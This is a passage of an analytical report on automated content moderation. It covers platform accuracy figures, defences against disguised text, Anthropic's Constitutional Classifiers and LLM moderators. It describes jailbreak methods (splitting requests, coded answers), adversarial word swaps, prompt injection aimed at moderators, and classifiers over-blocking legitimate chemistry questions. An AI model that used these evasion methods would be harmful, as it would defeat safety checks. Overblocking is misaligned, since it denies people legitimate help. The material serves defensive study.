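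The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, so platforms do publish a figure called "recall". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results for eight platforms. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items judged |
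|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 60–90% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

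The calculation works because every error is either a miss or a wrong flag. With *A* for accuracy, *P* for precision and *r* for recall, the share of violations among the items judged is

(1 − *A*) / ((1 − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *P*) / *P*)

provided that all three figures describe the same decisions. Snapchat's can't. If there are 100 violations and recall is 95%, the software catches 95 and misses five. A precision of 94% means about six wrong flags. Even if there were no other items at all, 95 of 106 decisions would be right, so accuracy could not be below about 90%.

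The other platforms seem to have measured very different things. About 1% or less of the items on Facebook were violations, which could describe ordinary posts. On TikTok the share was about 96%, which doesn't describe everything people upload.

According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review in the same six months, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These numbers match TikTok's "recall" and "precision". Its recall therefore appears to be the share of known violations that software dealt with alone, so a harmful video that nobody found would not lower it. That share can also rise because people do less of the work. According to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's EU removals in the first half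 of 2026, while the company had 41% fewer human moderators for the region than in October 2024.

So these figures don't show that TikTok catches 94% of harmful content and Facebook 52%. Facebook's figure may be closer to recall in the usual sense, and if so it is a remarkable admission, but it still counts only the missed posts that somebody recognised. Taken literally, YouTube's 0.15% would mean that its software misses nearly everything, but perhaps YouTube counted only the decisions that software made with no person involved.

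Comparing one platform's figures over time is also unreliable. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the new template shows 91.8% for the second half. That is a tenfold rise in the error rate, but the software is unlikely to have become that much worse in six months. TikTok had started to include comments, and its reported removals rose from about 28 million to 112 million.

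The breakdown by language could help test the complaint that Meta's systems do worse outside English. Facebook and Instagram supplied figures for all 24 official languages. X covered only seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. These figures predate Meta's 2026 rollout, so it will be useful to compare them with later reports.

The law also requires platforms to send a statement to a public database whenever they restrict someone's content. The eight platforms sent 630 million of these in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that the database often disagreed with the platforms' own reports. YouTube, for instance, reported about 30 million removals, made on its own initiative, of user content that broke its terms, but the database had only 170,000 such removals. X marked almost all its decisions as made without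 automation, though it usually acted on the day the content appeared.

Better record-keeping could fix those discrepancies, but the database still wouldn't show whether harmful posts evade moderation, because posts that a platform leaves up have no entry. Outsiders also can't check whether a removal was right, because the statements don't include or identify the posts.

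## Trials of countermeasures

A trial that changes only one thing can show whether a particular fix works, which platforms' own figures rarely do because companies change their software, staff and rules at the same time. Researchers have tested several fixes for disguised content and a few for harmful combinations of harmless elements, but mostly on material that nobody had adapted to evade the fix.

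### Cleaning the input

The simplest countermeasure is to undo a disguise before the classifier reads the text. For example, a program can replace lookalike characters with standard letters, using a list published by the Unicode Consortium. This takes little computation and no retraining, but it misses lookalikes that aren't on the list, coded words, and harmful combinations of undisguised elements.

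Cleaning can also damage ordinary writing. A program that replaced every Cyrillic lookalike with a Latin letter would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". Engineers can limit the replacement to words that mix alphabets, but some legitimate words do that too, such as "β-carotene". Rejoining split Chinese characters is riskier still, because the components are often words themselves. For example, a program could turn 女子 ("woman") into 好 ("good").

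Simple text matching can block harmless words. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for the internet service AOL because a profanity filter found a four-letter swear word inside the town's name. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, use this case to warn against filters that ignore a community's own rules. Removing spaces to catch broken-up swear words causes similar mistakes, since "this hit song" then contains one.

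A platform can also turn the text into a picture and have a vision-language model read it as it appears on screen, instead of correcting the characters. When Wang and colleagues tried this in SinoGlyphBench, it helped slightly with foreign lookalikes but made the models worse at split characters. Lookalikes may be the more important disguise to catch, because someone who wants to be read would probably choose them. In 200 comparisons of the two disguises, human judges preferred the lookalikes in 148 and the split characters in 20. However, reading pictures needs a larger model.

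Wang and colleagues also warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm. Dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are common in harmless posts.

### Training on altered examples

Engineers can also leave the text as it is and add altered examples to the training data. This works well for the kinds of alteration in those examples. Training on CamHarmTI's hidden words, for instance, raised one model's detection of words formed by a scene from under 1% to 89%. The method is much less reliable for other alterations, so engineers need new examples whenever the disguises change.

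Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared this approach with two others. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on the ToxiGen dataset and on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people. A program with access to each classifier's internal workings then swapped words in 7,400 texts to make the classifier mislabel them, and succeeded with 33% to 69% of them. The altered test set contained only these successes, so every classifier started with almost zero accuracy on it.

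Another approach was to switch off attention heads. An attention head is a small component of a language model that calculates how much the model should draw on the other words in a text when it reads each word. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and checked whether the classifier made fewer mistakes on altered texts. In the RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw, switching off a single head restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy.

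The remaining approach, adversarial training, trains the classifier while shifting the numbers that represent the words in the direction that most increases its error. Each table cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on altered text.

| Method | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 82% / 0% | 86% / 0% |
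| Two heads switched off | 95% / 66% | 94% / 73% | 81% / 29% | 86% / 30% |
| Adversarial training | 95% / 43% | 95% / 69% | 83% / 35% | 87% / 39% |
| Altered examples added | 89% / 66% | 84% / 59% | 83% / 45% | 86% / 59% |

On Jigsaw, switching off heads lowered scores on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points and needed no retraining, while adding altered examples to the training data lowered them by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen, adding altered examples worked best and did not lower scores on ordinary text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's explanation is that classifiers trained on Jigsaw depend heavily on one head, which the word swaps exploit, while those trained on ToxiGen rely on many. In their account, no single head in the ToxiGen classifiers is worth switching off, and retraining can adjust many heads without damaging a crucial one.

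The Jigsaw result is weak evidence that the method catches disguised abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic. The program fooled RoBERTa with 2,415 texts, so at least 1,832 of those, or 76%, were harmless comments that RoBERTa wrongly flagged after the changes. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore have scored at least 76% on the 2,415 texts, more than the 73% from switching off two heads.

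The researchers found that the crucial head mainly signals toxicity, so switching it off probably helped by making the classifier flag less. This would also explain why performance on ordinary texts fell so little, since only about 8% of them were toxic. When the researchers raised that share to 90%, switching off the head lowered RoBERTa's performance by almost 37 points.

The ToxiGen results are more relevant to evasion because about half of those texts were toxic. Training on altered examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered text from zero to 59%, though random guessing would get about 50%. The researchers also created the altered texts to fool the undefended classifiers, so a new search against the improved ones would probably find more texts that fool them.

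### Judging the parts together

Cleaning content and training on disguises don't help when each part is harmless and undisguised, so the system has to judge the parts together. MiShield did this with sets of pictures in a laboratory test. Anthropic has tested it on live traffic, judging a user's question together with an AI's answer.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop the chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the question and the answer. Testers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having Claude answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question while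 Claude is still writing. They then reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a smaller classifier first.

Paid testers looked for ways to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The table counts a serious failure when a single method worked on more than five of them.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier version | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
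|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer judged separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Judged together, small classifier first | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Judged together, probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Judging the two together halved both the rate of serious failures and the refusals, but testers found few failures in total. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the system in the second row, where the old rate would have given about four, so that difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the old rate, which is much better evidence that the rate fell. Anthropic also used newer models for some of the classifiers, so wider context may not explain the whole improvement.

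The system in the last row refused about one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic. Nearly all requests are presumably harmless, so its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But these errors can mostly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about a sensitive subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the system's first version, reports that the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that Claude had not refused.

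Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computing. The increase is small because the probe, a simple calculation, uses numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer, and passes only 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. A social media platform can't copy this directly, because people write the posts and no model has processed them yet. The system with a small classifier in front is a better guide to how much computing a platform would need.

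### Moderators that read written rules

A system that receives all the parts still has to determine which combinations to remove. Engineers can give an LLM moderator a written rule for this, such as one banning captions that turn an ordinary picture into a threat.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested vision-language models on Bluesky posts, giving them each post's text and pictures along with about 3,000 words of policy. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own system caught 12% of the harmful posts, and every post it flagged was harmful. Only about 27 of the posts were harmful, so the true share that Gemini catches could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The study didn't separate out posts whose elements are harmful only in combination.

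Giving the models the full policy instead of only short definitions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their verdicts closer to people's. With the full policy, Gemini cost about 1.2 cents a post, or roughly $12,000 a day for a platform with a million daily posts. The open model Gemma 4 did nearly as well and judged 49 posts a minute, so a platform of that size would need about 14 copies running day and night.

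In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open LLM made for content moderation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version had an accuracy of 46.3% on a test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a text counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would also score 46.3%. On a simpler public test, the larger version had an F1 score of 83.

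The model's main limitation for compositional harm is that it reads only text, so another program would have to describe any pictures to it. It is also slow. OpenAI recommends it for nuanced harms, for cases with too few examples to train a classifier, and for decisions that can wait. In March 2026 the company published ready-made rules for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the smaller version caught between 71% and 99% of harmful AI answers, depending on the kind of harm.

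A post can also contain instructions aimed at the moderator, which an ordinary classifier would not follow. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the operator's instructions to its model. The larger version resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%. OpenAI considers this resistance less important for a model that isn't meant to chat with users. But a moderator reads text from strangers, some of whom want it to fail. For this and other reasons, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that rules in a prompt are not stable enough to rely on alone.

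Newer models are designed to be faster. Ponak and colleagues describe PolicyLM, a small "decision model" that reads a written policy but returns scores between 0 and 1 instead of a written answer. They report that it is fast enough for live chat, where models that write their verdicts take seconds per check. Scores also let a platform adjust its threshold for flagging content. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) points out that a written verdict offers no direct way to trade false positives against misses.

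Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a similar model that checks a post against many policies at once. It scored 0.766 on the company's own test of how well models follow a policy, compared with 0.634 for its predecessor. These accounts come from organisations that promote the models, and speed doesn't show that a model can interpret elements in combination. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that accepts pictures as well as custom policies, so it could at least receive all the parts of a post that combines text and pictures.

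*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) proposes testing whether such models apply the rules they read by keeping the content fixed, changing the policy and counting how often the verdict changes. Verdicts can also change when they shouldn't, and *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can cause this. It proposes comparing each post with past decisions and deciding by a vote of the similar ones. This avoids the wording problem, but a new combination of elements may not resemble any past case.

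Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested models on 300 posts with slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and hateful use changed the reasons the models gave more than it changed their decisions, and no system reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned. The general-purpose models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, but the result suggests that a model given a rule about compositional harm could mention it in its explanation without using it to reach a decision. In the video tests described earlier, a written policy also barely changed the share of real harmful videos that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught.

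### What a second filter adds

If no single filter is good enough, a platform can use several. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful posts, and a post is caught if either one flags it. Of 1,000 harmful posts, the first filter misses 100. If the filters' errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those, so the pair misses 10, or 1%. If both filters fail on the same posts, the pair still misses 100.

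Many real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the miss rate of each filter and *c* is the correlation between their misses, the share of harmful posts that both miss is

*m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent errors.

How a platform combines the verdicts matters just as much. TikTok's router and similar systems pass only suspicious content to a second stage, so they act on a post only if both stages flag it.

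| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Wrong flags, independent errors | Misses, same errors | Wrong flags, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either filter flags | 1% | 1.99% | 10% | 1% |
| Act only if both flag | 19% | 0.01% | 10% | 1% |

A second stage of this kind saves money and prevents wrongful removals, but it also lets more harmful content through. Engineers can limit this by setting the first stage to flag more content, as Anthropic did.

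Filters that work differently are more likely to make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. But disguises that fool one filter often fool others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used their program to alter ToxiGen texts to fool BERT or RoBERTa, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, an older safety model from Meta. The alterations changed Llama Guard 2's verdict from right to wrong on 31% to 42% of the toxic texts.

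When harmless parts combine into something harmful, adding filters that each see only one part is almost useless. To help, a second filter has to receive something the first did not.

Human reviewers can be that second filter if they see the whole post and the conversation around it. A reviewer who sees only the cropped picture the software analyzed will tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers also can't catch a harmful post they never see, so a platform has to send them user reports and a sample of unflagged posts as well as the posts the software flags.

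Coop, a free review tool from the nonprofit ROOST, combines several of these layers to detect child abuse material. It checks images against fingerprints of known ones and can use classifiers to find new ones, including a classifier that OpenAI released in November. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags and report it to the American clearing house for such material. Fingerprints and classifiers should make quite different errors, because a new image matches no stored fingerprint but a classifier may still detect it.

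### Opponents who adapt

Two filters are hardest to keep independent when an attacker knows about both and looks for content that gets past them together. Few trials have included such an attacker. SinoGlyphBench used fixed rules to alter the characters, the Bluesky posts came from ordinary users, and the attention-head study didn't include another attack on its repaired classifiers.

In the best test of this kind, Anthropic's testers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final system, with rewards for success. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, but no method that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. DynaHate's annotators also attacked each retrained classifier, and more than a quarter of their entries still fooled the last one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a DynaHate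 annotator needed to fool a classifier only once, while Anthropic's testers needed a method that produced useful answers to most of the questions.

Experts outside the reward programme broke the version of Anthropic's system that had a small classifier in front, and found methods that worked for all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. A rate per attempt also understates the danger of a single discovery, because once one person finds a method, many others can use it until the company repairs the system.

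### Surveillance and wrongful removals

Using wider context has drawbacks that these trials didn't measure. To judge a post by its thread, its author's history or private messages, a platform has to read and process more of what people write. Critics can reasonably object that this increases surveillance, and that a system with more material to interpret will wrongly flag more of it for removal.

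Detection can be closely linked to surveillance. Guan and colleagues propose that image generators hide a signed identifier of the user in every picture. If their detector judges a picture and its caption harmful together, the system decodes the identifier and reveals who made the picture. This could deter people from making such posts, but a wrong flag would expose an innocent person, not just remove a post. If the system used the example classifier from the beginning, which has a false positive rate of 1%, to check a million posts with identifiable pictures, it would expose the makers of the pictures in 9,990 harmless posts and 900 harmful ones.

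The objection is weaker when a platform reads together only the parts of a single post. Someone who publishes four pictures and a caption together expects people to see them together, and the platform uses only data it already has. Many of the compositional cases in this field, including the memes and picture sets, require only that the platform read one post as a whole.

More context doesn't always lead to more wrongful removals. Anthropic's system refused fewer requests when it judged the question and answer together, and counter-speech is easier to recognise next to the post it answers. But a model that looks for hidden connections can find some that aren't there, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in some of the harmless picture sets.

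Using account history is harder to justify. Whether a slur is reclaimed or an insult can depend on who wrote it. The annotators for Chance and Chang's posts assumed that the writer belonged to the targeted group when they judged reclamation. A platform that wanted to do the same would have to ask about or guess a user's ethnicity or sexuality, which could cause more harm than the wrongful removals it prevents.

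A platform can limit the intrusion by reading each post as a whole and consulting the thread or the account only when the post remains ambiguous. If it did this for 5.5% of posts, the share that Anthropic's probe passed on for further checking, it would look more closely at 55,000 of every million. But a message like "See you outside your office at six" might never look ambiguous enough to trigger the check. For such threats, looking at the history between the two accounts is less intrusive if the recipient has reported the message.
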